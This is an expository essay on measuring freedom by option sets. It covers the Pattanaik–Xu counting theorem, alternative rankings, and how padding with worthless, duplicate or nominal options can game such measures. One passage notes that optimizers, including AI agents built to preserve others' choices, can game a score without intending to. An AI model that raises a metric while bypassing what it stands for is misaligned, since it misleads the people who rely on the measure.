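# Measuring freedom by the size of an option set, and whether the measure can be gamed

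## Option sets, freedom and what it means to game a measure

The measurement of freedom of choice is a small field between economics and political philosophy. Researchers in it look for rules that compare sets of options by how much freedom they give a person. Costella (2023), in *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings*, dates the modern literature to a 1990 paper by the economists Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu, whose rule simply counts the options. Later writers have proposed many other rules. Some weigh options by how much the person would prefer them, and others give credit only for options that differ from those already in the set.

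Researchers measure freedom by the options people have because the outcome of a choice reveals little about how free the person was. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, gives the example of Jill, a new graduate whose favourite occupation is civil engineering. In one setting it is the only job open to her, and in the other she chooses it from a broad array of attractive occupations. An evaluation that records only the job she ends up with gives the same result in both settings. Foster objects that it leaves out the jobs she was able to turn down.

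In *Human Rights and Capabilities* (2005), the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen compares Mahatma Gandhi, fasting in protest against British rule in India, with a starving famine victim. Neither was well nourished, but Gandhi could have eaten.

### Sets, rankings and measures

An option set, also called a menu or an opportunity set in economics, is a collection of mutually exclusive options from which a person can take exactly one. Because the options exclude one another, combinations count as separate options. For example, if Jill can teach in the mornings and practise engineering in the afternoons, her set contains that arrangement as well as full-time teaching and full-time engineering. The definition also requires that Jill make the choice herself. Foster shows why this matters by imagining that a person's mortal enemy chooses for them. The enemy will pick the worst option, so adding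 an option either changes nothing or makes things worse, and more options no longer bring more freedom, as they ordinarily would.

A ranking of option sets specifies, for sets A and B, whether A offers at least as much freedom as B. Foster requires two things of any such ranking. Every set must offer at least as much freedom as itself, and if A offers at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then A must offer at least as much as C. The ranking need not settle every comparison. On a very cautious ranking, for example, A offers at least as much freedom as B only if A contains everything in B. This ranking puts {bus, train, bicycle} above {bus, train}, but it cannot compare {car} with {bus, train}. With three options there are seven non-empty sets and 21 pairs of them, of which this ranking orders 12. With ten options it orders about 11 per cent of the pairs. Much of the field's work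 is a search for defensible rules that settle more comparisons.

A measure attaches a number to each set. Any measure ranks all the sets, since any two numbers can be compared, but different measures can yield the same ranking. Suppose a rule puts three-option sets above two-option sets, and two-option sets above sets with a single option. The scores 1, 2 and 3 fit that rule, and so do 1, 4 and 9. The third option adds as much as the second did under the first set of scores, but more under the other. The ranking alone can therefore show that Jill is freer with many occupations open to her than with one, but not that she is five times as free. A government or a company that wants to trade freedom against cost needs amounts, so if it has only a ranking, it will be tempted to use whatever number is at hand.

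### Two aspects of freedom, two kinds of value

Option sets cover only part of what people mean by freedom. Sen calls that part the opportunity aspect: what a person is really able to do or achieve. The process aspect concerns how the choice comes about, and in particular whether anyone forces it. Sen (2004), in *Elements of a Theory of Human Rights*, separates the two with a woman named Rima, who has decided to go out for the evening. If the authorities make her stay at home and polish other people's shoes, she loses on both counts, since someone else has chosen for her and has chosen something she would not have done. If they order her out of the house instead, she spends the evening much as she meant to. Her freedom has suffered all the same, chiefly in its process aspect. (Sen grants that the opportunity aspect may suffer too, if having the alternative of staying in counts as an opportunity.)

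Jill's case can go wrong in similar ways. Her society might strike engineering from the list of jobs fit for women before she chooses, a village chieftain might pressure her into adopting the chieftain's preferences, or an official might make the choice for her. Removing engineering shrinks her option set, and a good ranking will reflect the loss. The chieftain's pressure can leave the set unchanged, so a rule based only on sets will not reflect it.

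Sen's 2005 paper gives a reason to think that no improvement in the account of opportunities would close this gap. Women tend to outlive men when both receive the same care. A planner who cared only about equal opportunity to live long could therefore argue for giving men more medical attention than women with the same complaint, which would be unfair even if it made lifespans more equal. The rules for ranking option sets all concern the opportunity aspect of freedom, so a person could score high on any of them and still be bullied a good deal.

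The opportunity aspect raises a further dispute about why options are worth having. Options can have instrumental value, as means to something else, and intrinsic value, as things worth having in their own right. Standard economics has mostly considered only instrumental value. Sen (1987) illustrates this in *Freedom of Choice* with the budget set, which contains every bundle of goods that a consumer can afford. In textbook theory, the value of the whole set is the value of the one bundle that the consumer picks, so on this theory the consumer would be "exactly as well off" if all the other bundles were taken away.

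Sen doubts that this is as reasonable as economists suppose. He separately objects to an inference often made with it, that a person whose choice has not changed cannot have lost any freedom. The inference fails because how much freedom a person has, how much it contributes to their well-being, and how much it weighs in judging a society are separate matters. An economist could insist that losing the bundles did the consumer no harm and still admit that the consumer is now less free.

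The instrumental view can also give extra options more value than the budget example suggests, because the example assumes that the consumer's preferences are fixed and known. Foster points out that Jill may be unsure of hers. If she cannot yet tell whether she will prefer teaching or engineering, keeping both open is useful. Sher (2015), in *Evaluating Allocations of Freedom*, bases the instrumental half of a model on the same idea, that someone who gets a menu now and chooses from it later, when they know more, has reason to want flexibility.

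Flexibility cannot explain everything, though. Sher describes Ann, who would never criticize the government because she believes in loyalty to it no matter what. The option of criticizing it has no instrumental value for Ann, who will never use it. Anyone who nonetheless thinks it wrong for the government to withdraw that option has some reason to credit it with intrinsic value. Sher's own proposal scores a menu by a weighted average,

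overall value = α × instrumental value + (1 − α) × intrinsic value,

where α lies between 0 and 1. Sher proves that the overall score must take this form if it has the same mathematical structure as its two components and responds positively to increases in both and to nothing else. The theorem leaves open what α is, and it leaves open which options have intrinsic value and how much. Those remain value judgements, as Sher acknowledges.

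Costella values unchosen options for another reason, which is that they make self-expression possible. People can express what they care about by choosing a career, or a present for a partner, but only if there were other options they could turn down. On this view, Jill has a reason to value a long list of occupations even if she has wanted to build bridges since she was six.

These disputes matter in practice for Sen's capability approach, which assesses how people are faring by what they are able to do and be. A person's capability set contains the alternative combinations of doings and beings, such as being well nourished, being educated and travelling, that the person can choose between. The approach judges advantage by this set and not merely by the life the person ends up leading, so it needs a way to tell when one set offers more than another. Foster regards this as its main challenge.

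### Gaming and padding

Gaming a measure means improving a score without improving what the score stands for. *Notes on Targeting* (2023), an essay on the use of targets in public policy, describes emergency departments with a waiting-time target where patients sit in ambulances outside before the official wait begins. This improves the recorded figure, although patients wait just as long. The essay adds that a target for the number of surgical operations encourages hospitals to do many simple operations instead of a single long and complex one.

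The ambulance trick puts a false figure in the record. The operations trick leaves the record accurate, since every operation took place, but the count treats a minor operation and a major one as equal. Bevan and Hood (2006) argue in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, a study of targets in the English health service, that government by targets assumes both that a part can stand for the whole and that gaming does not matter. Someone who uses a count of options to stand for a person's freedom is making the first assumption.

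By definition, gaming a measure does not require any particular motive. An optimizer, meaning any person, firm or machine that searches for the actions that most raise a given score, may game a measure without intending to deceive anyone, because the easiest way to raise the score happens to bypass what the score stands for. This applies equally to a hospital manager and to the AI agents that some researchers have built to keep other agents' choices open.

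Padding is what an optimizer does to a measure of freedom when it raises the score by adding worthless options, near-duplicates or nominal options.

A worthless option is one that nobody with a preference counted as reasonable would ever choose from the set. If a canteen sells fresh cheese sandwiches and yesterday's at the same price, nobody with a reasonable preference takes a stale one while fresh ones remain. Once the fresh ones have gone, a stale sandwich may be better than going hungry, and then it is no longer worthless. Whether an option is worthless therefore depends on the set it is in. Ann's freedom to criticize the government is not worthless in this sense, because many reasonable people would use it even though she will not. A worthless option has no instrumental value by definition, so anyone who thinks it adds to a person's freedom in a way worth caring about has to find some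 other kind of value in it.

A near-duplicate differs from an existing option only in ways that do not matter to the chooser. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) mentions the choice between two equally effective and equally sustainable brands of washing liquid. A shop that stocked one brand and now stocks both has doubled its count. Costella would give the shop no credit for this, on the assumption that only meaningfully different options add to a set's value for self-expression. But labels do not always show whether two options are near-duplicates. The encyclopedia entry cautions that the choice between the brands would begin to matter if one turned out to affect people's health.

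A nominal option is one that appears on the list but that the person cannot take. The same entry describes a woman who has the right to vote, and whom nobody would stop, but who lives 200 kilometres from the nearest polling station and has no way to get there. Voting is on the list of things she may do but not in her option set. Sher considers an intermediate case, a commonly owned bicycle that someone else is using one time in three. The list of places the bicycle gives access to would be the same as for a private owner, but the would-be rider has a two in three chance of reaching each place and otherwise stays at home.

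Nominal options are like the patients in the ambulances, because the record no longer matches the facts. Any rule for ranking sets goes wrong if the list includes things people cannot do, so the remedy is to check what they can do, not to improve the rule. Checking does not help with stale sandwiches and second brands of washing liquid, because they really are on the shelf, just as the hospital really did carry out its many small operations. Any remedy for these would have to be a change to the rule.

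Whether they need a remedy depends on whether every added option adds freedom, and the main views disagree about that. Foster observes that few people would reject weak monotonicity, the requirement that adding an option never reduces freedom. Strict monotonicity, which requires that every added option increases freedom, is far more contentious. Someone who accepts it must say that the canteen has made its customers freer, if only slightly, so the higher score is correct and padding the menu did not game the measure. Someone who rejects it would say that the score has risen but freedom has not. Foster also says that larger sets offer better opportunities only if the new options have positive value and the extra burden of deciding among them does not outweigh the benefit. Padding is quite likely to fail both conditions.

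A rule can define freedom correctly and still be unsafe as a target. Suppose that freedom really is a matter of how many options a person has. An optimizer told to increase it would still add whatever options cost least to supply, and these need not be the ones that made anybody want people to be freer. The score would be accurate, but the policy would waste money. A rule can also be hard to game and still be a poor definition. If a set is judged by its best item alone, a canteen can't raise its score by adding stale sandwiches, and the score is hard to inflate as long as every option on the list is real. But if engineering is Jill's best option, the rule gives her the same score whether she could have chosen any career or only that one.

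## The case for counting options

The counting rule ranks option sets only by how many options they contain. If Jill can choose among twelve occupations and her cousin among eleven, Jill has more freedom of occupation under this rule, whatever the occupations are. In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, Pattanaik and Xu (1990) proved that the counting rule is the only ranking of freedom that meets three requirements. The rule is hard to believe when stated on its own, but each of the requirements looks modest.

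### The axioms and the proof

Let A ≽ B mean that A offers at least as much freedom as B, A ≻ B that it offers more, and A ~ B that they offer the same amount. The two general requirements on rankings still apply, one of which is that if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. Pattanaik and Xu add three axioms.

No-choice indifference requires all one-option sets to offer the same freedom:

{x} ~ {y} for any options x and y.

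A person with only one option has no choice, whether that option is to eat lobster or to eat gruel.

Strict monotonicity, which the theorem needs only for pairs, requires two options to offer more freedom than either of them alone:

{x, y} ≻ {x} whenever x and y are different.

A second option creates a choice where there was none.

Independence requires that adding the same new option to two sets, or removing it from both, leaves their ranking unchanged:

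A ≽ B if and only if A ∪ {x} ≽ B ∪ {x}, for any x in neither A nor B.

Both sets gain or lose the same thing, so the change seems to give no reason to revise the comparison.

The proof starts with pairs. Let x, y, z and w be four different options.

1. No-choice indifference gives {x} ~ {z}. Add y to both sets, and independence gives {x, y} ~ {z, y}.
2. No-choice indifference also gives {y} ~ {w}. Add z to both sets, and independence gives {z, y} ~ {z, w}.
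3. Both results involve {z, y}, so {x, y} ~ {z, w}.

Every pair therefore ties with every other pair. Two pairs that share an option need only the first step. No axiom compares one pair with another directly. The result comes from swapping one option at a time, and each swap preserves the tie because any two options rank equally when each is the only one available.

The same argument works for sets of every size. Suppose all sets of k options tie, and let A and B be two sets of k + 1 options. If A and B share an option, removing it from both leaves two sets of k options, which tie, and putting it back preserves the tie. If they share nothing, we can replace one option in B with one from A. The new set shares an option with A and another with B, so it ties with both, and hence A ~ B. One-option sets tie by assumption, so pairs tie, then triples, and so on.

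That leaves sets of different sizes. Let B be any set, b an option in it and a an option outside it. Strict monotonicity gives {a, b} ≻ {b}. By independence, adding the other members of B to both sides, one at a time, preserves this ranking, so B ∪ {a} ≻ B. Adding one or more options therefore always increases freedom. If A has more options than B, let C be a subset of A with as many options as B. Then A ≻ C and C ~ B, so A ≻ B. The counting rule is therefore the only ranking that can satisfy the three axioms, and it is easy to check that it does.

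Anyone who accepts independence and grants that a second option adds freedom must also grant that a thousandth does. The axiom about pairs looks far weaker than strict monotonicity for sets of every size, but combined with independence it implies strict monotonicity.

The theorem also settles every comparison, although nobody assumed that a ranking of freedom must do so. Foster, whose proof is similar, points this out. With three options, set inclusion, the very cautious ranking described earlier, leaves nine pairs of sets unsettled. The axioms make six of these pairs ties and rank the larger set higher in the other three.

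The controversial part of the counting rule is that it ranks the larger set higher. Gekker and Piggins (2009), in *Evaluating Opportunities When People are Uncertainty Averse*, imagine a diner who prefers steak to all other food. One menu offers only steak, and another offers monkfish, lamb, risotto and salad. Neither menu contains the other, so set inclusion cannot compare them. The counting rule ranks the second menu higher because it has more dishes. This is reasonable if the question is which menu offers more choice, even though the diner would rather have the steak.

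Gekker and Piggins doubt that people must value a larger menu more. If the dish is picked at random with unknown odds, a cautious diner who has never tried monkfish may want it off the menu. But this diner, like someone whose enemy chooses for them, is no longer choosing, so the example does not refute strict monotonicity as an axiom about freedom.

### The authors' own view of the rule

Pattanaik and Xu do not recommend the counting rule. In their abstract, they call the axioms plausible and the rule a "naive principle". *Value Neutrality and the Ranking of Opportunity Sets* (Garnett 2015) describes them as critics of the rule and cites their remark that a blue car and a train seem to offer more freedom than a blue car and a red one. In a 2000 paper, they ranked option sets in a way that takes into account how similar the options are.

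Anyone who accepts the axioms of Pattanaik and Xu's theorem has to accept the counting rule, so anyone who finds the rule absurd has to say which axiom is false. The EconPapers index lists 193 citations of their paper, and much of the later literature is about which axiom to reject. But some people defend counting, or at least give reasons for it, and not all of their reasons depend on the axioms.

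### Counting when nothing is known about preferences

Foster reads the theorem as addressing how to measure freedom with unrealistically little information. An observer who cannot tell one option from another can only count them. The complaint that the rule ignores everything except the number of options is fair, but it is weak if no other information is available.

A probabilistic argument also supports counting options. Foster describes a proposal by the economist Kenneth Arrow for ranking option sets. An observer assigns a probability to each preference a person might turn out to have and averages the value of the best option under each. When every preference ordering is equally likely, Arrow's ranking can reduce to counting.

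In *Power and freedom in mechanisms*, Basteck and Lojkine (2026) prove a related result that does not require the observer to know how strongly people prefer their first choice to their second. Suppose that there are n possible outcomes, that a person can choose from k of them, and that every strict ordering of the n outcomes is equally likely to be theirs. A larger k then gives them a better chance of getting an outcome in their top one, top two, top three, and so on. The chance of getting their favourite is k/n, and the average rank of what they get is (n + 1)/(k + 1). With ten possible outcomes, the average rank is 5.5 for a person with one option, about 3.7 with two options, and about 1.8 with five.

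This is a good argument for an observer who really is that ignorant. It treats options as means to getting what one wants, whereas Pattanaik and Xu, as Foster notes, were concerned with the intrinsic value of freedom, so the two lines of support are separate. But the argument makes a strong assumption, that every outcome is equally likely to be the person's favourite. In the canteen, a stale sandwich would be as likely a favourite as a fresh one. An observer who knows that people usually prefer fresh sandwiches cannot use the argument. The assumption rules out worthless options from the start, so the result cannot show that counting is reliable when some options are worthless.

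Basteck and Lojkine count options to measure how much freedom people have when the outcome also depends on what others do. They study mechanisms, which are procedures that turn everyone's stated preferences into an outcome, and consider only those in which nobody can gain by misstating their preferences. A person's menu is the set of outcomes they could bring about by changing their own stated preferences while everyone else's stay fixed. Suppose three people take turns choosing from three objects. The first has a menu of three, the second two and the third one. If every ordering of the objects is equally likely, they get their favourites with probability 1, 2/3 and 1/3.

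In a vote between yes and no, a voter has two outcomes to choose from if their vote is decisive and only one if it is not. The expected number of options is therefore 1 plus the probability of being decisive. The standard indices of voting power are that probability under different assumptions about the other voters, so counting options generalizes a measure that political scientists already use.

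Basteck and Lojkine prove a stronger result by comparing menus by set inclusion where they can. If each outcome could be a person's clear favourite, one mechanism leaves everybody at least as well off as another, and somebody better off in some case, exactly when nobody loses options and somebody gains some. They also count options because often neither of two menus contains the other. The count excludes nominal options, since a menu contains only outcomes that the person can bring about. It also treats two outcomes as one if the person would be indifferent between them under every preference the model allows. For instance, when two strangers swap the objects they receive, this doesn't add an option to anybody else's menu.

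### Neutrality between ways of life

A government often knows a good deal about what its citizens prefer. Some liberals think, partly on principle, that it should still leave this knowledge, and its own opinions about which lives are good, out of its measure of freedom.

The philosopher Hillel Steiner takes this furthest. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty*, Steiner counts a person as unfree to do something only if other people's actions make it physically impossible. A robber who says "your money or your life" makes refusal much less attractive but not impossible. Steiner excludes threats because counting them as constraints would make freedom depend on what the victim wants.

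People can apply Steiner's measure without agreeing about what is desirable, but the options it counts do not always match the option sets that economists rank. If a woman cannot vote because she lives 200 kilometres from the polling station, and no one else's conduct caused her difficulty, Steiner would say that she is free to vote. His measure would therefore count an option that she has only in name.

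Ian Carter, who studied with Steiner, has developed the idea into a theory of measurement. In *A measure of freedom*, Carter (1999) observes that liberals who talk of equalizing or maximizing freedom assume that people can have more or less of it. In an interview, *Grounding Equal Freedom*, Carter (2021) explains why he thinks the amount must not depend on what the options are worth. The freedom to practise a religion has specific value, which comes from the value of practising a religion. Carter holds that freedom also has non-specific value, meaning it is worth having whatever it is the freedom to do. If he is right, we need to know how much freedom a person has, and we can't find out by adding up the worth of their options, because that measures only specific value.

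The philosophers Ronald Dworkin and Will Kymlicka concluded that talk of overall freedom is redundant because it reduces to talk of the value of particular freedoms. Carter agrees that this would follow if all measures of freedom were based on value, but replies that they considered only measures of that sort.

Carter would instead add up the quantity of action open to a person, measured by the physical changes they can make to their surroundings. He counts combinations of actions rather than single actions. This helps with a difficulty in Steiner's view, since most laws punish people for doing something without making it impossible. A law that punishes trespass with a week in jail leaves everyone able to trespass, but it removes the combination of trespassing today and going to work tomorrow. An option set must also consist of such combinations if its options are to exclude one another.

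Carter hoped that the physical measure would avoid some of the counting rule's oddities. Garnett quotes Carter's example of a shopper who can choose among 21 brands of washing powder instead of seven. Carter denied that this triples the shopper's freedom, because the shopper could already wash clothes and an extra brand adds little beyond the act of taking it off the shelf.

The philosopher Matthew Kramer pointed out that counting combinations undoes the advantage. If the shopper can combine any brand with any of ten ways to spend the afternoon, seven brands give 70 combinations and 21 brands give 210, still three times as many. Carter accepted that his formula might be at fault. This is discouraging for anyone who wants a neutral count that gives less weight to near-duplicates.

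Garnett argues only that a count should be one component of the measure, and I think the case is better for being more modest.

He lists five reasons liberals give for some neutrality between values. The state may be mistaken about what is worth doing. Even true beliefs about value do not amount to knowledge unless people can challenge them in practice. Everyone may benefit from what others discover by living differently. Acting on one's own values is part of a good life. Finally, it is wrong to coerce people for reasons they reasonably reject.

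These reasons seem to support variety rather than numbers. A state that permitted only heterosexual marriage but issued the licences in many fonts would do nothing for any of the five. Garnett grants this, but argues that judgements of variety depend on how we classify things. We group baseball's pitchers with its shortstops, and put poets in a different class, because of interests we happen to share. Someone who sorted occupations by first letter would put the poets with the pitchers. A state that wants to be neutral about values has some reason to be neutral about classifications too, and so to give some weight to the number of options. Garnett ends up with three components: the specific value of the options, their variety and their quantity. The weight each deserves depends on how strong the reasons for neutrality are.

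The economist Robert Sugden objects that counting is not neutral either. To count options, we must first decide what makes two options different, and Sugden argues that any such decision rests on assumptions about what people might normally or reasonably want. Carter's physical measure, for instance, favours a physicist's view of action over an artist's. Carter replies that a measure can be defined without reference to values even if there are ethical reasons for choosing it. Garnett thinks that this partly misses Sugden's point but that the general line is sound, because we also use our reasons for valuing opportunity to decide what counts as one.

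That reply keeps measurement possible, but it makes the unit of counting depend on an ethical argument. Garnett compares a fridge that holds fifty identical cans of Coke with one that holds five hundred. The second fridge offers ten times as many options if each can counts separately, but both offer only one if identical cans count as the same option. Pattanaik and Xu's theorem cannot settle which count is right, because it takes the list of options as given and applies equally well to either list.

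### The complete ranking closest to set inclusion

A mathematical result also supports counting. In *Best Complete Approximations of Preference Relations*, Nishimura and Ok (2023) asked which complete ranking, meaning one that compares every pair of sets, comes closest to set inclusion.

The answer depends on how one measures the distance between two rankings. Nishimura and Ok compare the choices each ranking would lead to. A person guided by a ranking may pick, from any collection of menus, any menu that no other menu in the collection beats. For each collection, they count the menus that only one of the two rankings allows the person to pick, then add up these counts over all possible collections. By this measure, the counting rule is closer to set inclusion than any other complete ranking is.

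With two options, x and y, inclusion cannot compare {x} with {y}, and counting ranks them equally. A person guided by either ranking may pick either menu, so the distance between the two rankings is zero. With three options, the rankings differ because inclusion cannot compare {z} with {x, y}, while counting ranks {x, y} higher. But if we allow the empty menu, as Nishimura and Ok do, there are 255 possible collections of menus, and the two rankings lead to different choices in only 24 of them.

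Nishimura and Ok warn that the result is not an argument for using the counting rule in practice. Anyone with a reason to treat some options as more significant than others should give it little weight. The result also depends on the measure of distance. An older measure, due to Kemeny, Snell and Bogart, counts disagreements about pairs. On that measure, a tie between {x} and {y} adds two judgements to the inclusion ranking, whereas putting {x} above {y} adds only one. With two options, the complete rankings closest to inclusion therefore put one single-option set above the other arbitrarily, and the counting rule is not among them.

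Another reason for caution is that the argument assumes strict monotonicity from the start. Set inclusion already ranks every set strictly above its smaller subsets, and Nishimura and Ok prove that the best approximation always preserves these rankings. Someone who denies that adding a stale sandwich makes the canteen's customers freer therefore has no reason to want a ranking close to set inclusion.

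### Which axiom does the work

Foster shows that weakening strict monotonicity, the axiom most obviously related to padding, allows only one ranking besides counting, which treats all sets as equally free. His result replaces strict monotonicity with weak monotonicity, so that a second option may leave freedom unchanged, and keeps the other two axioms. All single-option sets still tie with one another, and so do all pairs, so a second option adds freedom either in every case or in none. If it always adds freedom, the counting rule follows. If it never does, independence extends the tie to sets of every size.

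Independence has two parts, and Foster thinks only the first is beyond reasonable doubt. The first is that adding the same option to two sets should not reverse their ranking. The second is that the ranking should also survive when options are removed, which is more demanding because it means a difference between two sets can never stop mattering. Suppose one canteen sells two kinds of stale sandwich and another sells only one of them. The first may offer slightly more freedom. If both then add the same long menu of hot meals, the extra stale sandwich may make no difference, yet full independence requires the first canteen to still rank higher.

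If we keep only the half about adding options, together with weak monotonicity and no-choice indifference, the surviving rules are capped counts. A capped count scores a set by

min(|A|, k),

where |A| is the number of options in A and k is the cap. With a cap of five, a set of five options ties with a set of fifty. The argument is short. If an extra option makes no difference at some size, then adding another option to both sets preserves the tie, so an extra option makes no difference at the next size either. Freedom therefore rises with each option until it stops rising for good. Nothing in the axioms determines where it stops. A cap of one gives the ranking on which all sets are equal, and a cap as large as the total number of options gives the ordinary counting rule.

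| Monotonicity | Independence | Rankings that remain, given no-choice indifference |
|---|---|---|
| Strict for pairs | Both halves | Counting rule |
| Weak | Both halves | Counting rule, or all sets equal |
| Strict for pairs | Adding only | Capped counts with a cap of two or more |
| Weak | Adding only | Capped counts with any cap |

Every ranking in the table depends only on the number of options. Dropping no-choice indifference has a much larger effect, even if strict monotonicity and both halves of independence are kept. It allows set inclusion and also weighted counting, which gives each option a positive weight and scores a set by the sum of its weights. If engineering has a weight of 5, teaching 3 and dishwashing 1, engineering alone (5) ranks above teaching and dishwashing together (4). Foster asks whether all complete rankings that satisfy monotonicity and independence have this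 form, but does not answer the question. The axioms do not determine the weights, so whoever sets them must make the value judgements that a plain count was supposed to avoid.

Foster concludes that no-choice indifference is the main source of Pattanaik and Xu's result. It removes all information about what the options are, so under the other axioms, sets can be compared only by how many options they contain. Sen attacks the same axiom for ignoring preferences. Foster argues that once information about preferences is available, supporters of the axiom have to explain why they would disregard it.

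Someone who counted options only because they knew nothing else about them has no answer to this objection, and should stop counting when they learn that Jill would much rather build bridges than wash dishes. But someone who counted in order to stay neutral already knew about Jill's preferences. They can reply that a Jill who can only be an engineer is luckier than a Jill who can only be a dishwasher, but no freer, because neither has a choice.

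## The case for weighing options by preference

The claim that an engineer and a dishwasher are equally unfree is plausible only because neither has a choice. If each could choose among three jobs, it would be harder to argue that the quality of the jobs makes no difference to their freedom. Sen's *Welfare, Freedom and Social Choice* (1990) replies to Pattanaik and Xu. In the example that Foster draws from this reply, one person can choose among a great, a terrific and a wonderful option, and another among a bad, an awful and a dismal one. They are equally free under the counting rule, but Sen objects that three dreadful options cannot offer as much freedom as three excellent ones.

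Sen and anyone who agrees with him have to give up one of Pattanaik and Xu's axioms, and the one to give up is no-choice indifference. They have to deny that a single excellent option always offers the same freedom as a single dreadful one. The tie between the two sets comes from the same one-option swaps as in the proof of the counting theorem, which here replace great with bad, terrific with awful and wonderful with dismal. These swaps only add options to both sides, so they use just the half of independence that Foster considers beyond reasonable doubt. Strict monotonicity plays no part in the tie, since neither set is larger.

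A defender of counting can still say that the person with excellent options is luckier but no freer. This reply is consistent but less attractive than it was for single options. People whose options are all dreadful often complain that they have no real choice, and the defender must reply that they have as much choice as anyone else with three options.

### The best-option rule

Foster replaces no-choice indifference with an extension axiom, under which one-option sets satisfy {x} ≽ {y} if and only if the person likes x at least as much as y. The simplest ranking that satisfies this axiom is the best-option rule, which economists call indirect utility. Under this rule, A ≽ B if and only if A contains an option that the person likes at least as much as everything in B.

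Foster proves that no other ranking satisfies extension together with three more axioms. Two of these, weak monotonicity for pairs and the adding half of independence, are familiar. The third, composition, requires that if A offers at least as much freedom as B and as D, then it offers at least as much as B and D combined. Foster needs only the case in which A and D have one option each. The counting rule violates composition because a pair of options ties with each of two other pairs but ranks below their four options combined.

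To prove this, let a be the person's favourite option in A. The extension axiom implies that {a} offers at least as much freedom as each option in A on its own. Applying composition repeatedly then gives {a} ≽ A. Weak monotonicity gives A ≽ {a}, so A ~ {a}. Likewise B ~ {b}, where b is the favourite in B. Therefore A ≽ B exactly when {a} ≽ {b}, and by the extension axiom this means that the person likes a at least as much as b. The proof uses independence only to extend weak monotonicity from pairs to larger sets.

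The economist David Kreps reached the same rule in 1979 without assuming a preference at the start. Ryan (2012) states the result in *Freedom of Opportunity*, a survey of the field. Suppose a person's ranking of sets is transitive and covers every pair of sets, and that whenever A ranks at least as high as B, adding B's options to A doesn't change A's rank. Then the ranking matches the best-option rule for some preference over the options.

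The rule's paradox lies in the step A ~ {a}, which implies that a person loses no freedom when somebody cuts her options down to the best one. Jill therefore gets the same score with engineering alone as with every career open to her. The rule even counts her as freer with only engineering open to her than with every occupation except engineering.

Foster thinks an economist would still naturally start from this rule, since a person can take only one option. Anyone who departs from it needs to explain how an option the person is certain not to choose can add anything. Foster warns that the departures look ad hoc without an explanation.

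### Rules that combine quality and number

An alternative to the rule is to consider both the best option and the number of options. In *Ranking opportunity sets*, Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu (1994) gave axioms for three such rules. The first compares sets by their best options and uses the number of options only to break ties. The second compares sets by the number of options and uses the best option to break ties. The third ranks one set at least as high as another only when it does at least as well on both criteria, and leaves the two unranked when neither set does.

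Suppose Jill prefers engineering (E) to teaching (T), and teaching to dishwashing (D). The table shows how the three rules, and a fourth from the same paper called leximax, order the seven possible sets. Leximax compares the best option in each set, then the second-best if those tie, and so on. If one set runs out of options first, the other ranks higher.

| Rule | Sets from most freedom to least |
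|---|---|
| Quality first | {E, T, D}; {E, T} and {E, D} tie; {E}; {T, D}; {T}; {D} |
| Count first | {E, T, D}; {E, T} and {E, D} tie; {T, D}; {E}; {T}; {D} |
| Both must agree | The same, except that {E} against {T, D} is unsettled |
| Leximax | {E, T, D}; {E, T}; {E, D}; {E}; {T, D}; {T}; {D} |

The first two rules agree on 20 of the 21 pairs. They disagree only about whether Jill is freer with her favourite job alone or with a choice between the other two. Both rank three excellent options above three dreadful ones, and both count cutting a set down to its best member as a loss of freedom. But unlike leximax, they treat teaching and dishwashing as equally good additions to engineering.

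Sen proposed a more cautious ranking in 1991 that also depends on the lesser options. On this ranking, A ≽ B if one can pair every option in B with a different option in A that the person likes at least as much. This puts {E, T} above {E, D} but does not rank {E} against {T, D}. For five options in strict order of preference, Foster reports that Sen's ranking leaves about 15 per cent of pairs unranked, against about 10 per cent when quality and count must agree. Set inclusion leaves 61 per cent unranked.

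A planner might prefer to trade quality against number by averaging the number of options in a set and the score of its best option. Foster shows that such an average can violate even the adding half of independence. An option's score is the number of options in the universe that it beats or ties, including itself. If set A has three options and a best score of 7, its average is 5. If set B has four options and a best score of 5, its average is 4.5. Adding the same new option, with a score of 8, to both sets raises the averages to 6 for A and 6.5 for B, which puts B ahead.

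Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu use these rules to rank option sets by well-being, which combines freedom of choice with achieved utility. A defender of counting could therefore accept the quality-first rule as an account of how well off Jill is and still measure her freedom by the number of options. The rules also leave open Foster's question of what the option to wash dishes is worth to someone who will certainly build bridges, even though they count that option in Jill's favor.

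### Plural preferences

Plural-preference rules provide an explanation because they don't assume that only one preference matters. Foster's version starts from a list of admitted preferences. Option set A offers at least as much freedom as option set B (A ≽ B) if and only if, on every admitted preference, the best option in A is at least as good as the best option in B. If the best option in A is strictly better on at least one of them, A offers more freedom (A ≻ B).

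Suppose that a traveller may go by train, by car or by crawling, and that the list contains two preferences:

- train over car over crawling
- car over train over crawling.

The sets {train, car} and {train, crawling} tie on the first preference, because the train is the best option in both. On the second, {train, car} ranks higher, because its best option is the car and the other set's is the train. Hence {train, car} ≻ {train, crawling}, although the counting rule ranks them equally. Adding crawling to {train} or {train, car} makes no difference, because the traveller would not choose to crawl on either preference. Adding the car to {train} increases freedom, although it would not under the best-option rule if the traveller preferred trains. The two preferences rank {train} and {car} in opposite orders, so that comparison remains unsettled.

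The rule can rank one option set above another even when the admitted preferences disagree about every pair of options. Foster imagines Kamala, a Bollywood fan who wants dance scenes and no fights on some nights, and the reverse on others. Film W suits her first mood best and film Z suits her second, with X and Y in between for both. Her two rankings of the films are exact opposites, but {W, Z} still ranks above {X, Y} because it contains a better film for each mood.

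This assumes that Kamala knows her mood before she picks a film. If she had to buy the ticket first, a compromise such as Y might be the safest choice, and she would lose something if Y sold out. In a 2002 book, Sen proposed a stricter rule for people who must choose before they know what they will want. Under this rule, A ranks at least as high as B only if a single option in A is at least as good as everything in B on every admitted preference. A serious drawback is that {train, car} does not rank at least as high as itself, because neither the train nor the car is at least as good as the other on both preferences.

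Theorists disagree about whose preferences should count. Kreps, Arrow and Foster all start with a person who is uncertain about their own later preferences. Kreps infers the possible preferences from how the person ranks sets, while Arrow assigns each one a probability and a utility scale. Foster takes the possible preferences as given and uses neither probabilities nor utilities, so he cannot rank every pair of sets.

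Others count preferences that a person could reasonably hold, whether or not they ever will. Costella attributes this approach to Jones and Sugden (1982), Sugden (1998) and Pattanaik and Xu (1998). Puppe and Xu (2010), in *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*, report that Pattanaik and Xu favoured counting every preference a reasonable person might have. Puppe and Xu also mention using the preferences of everyone in the person's society, or the several points of view from which one person may judge the options.

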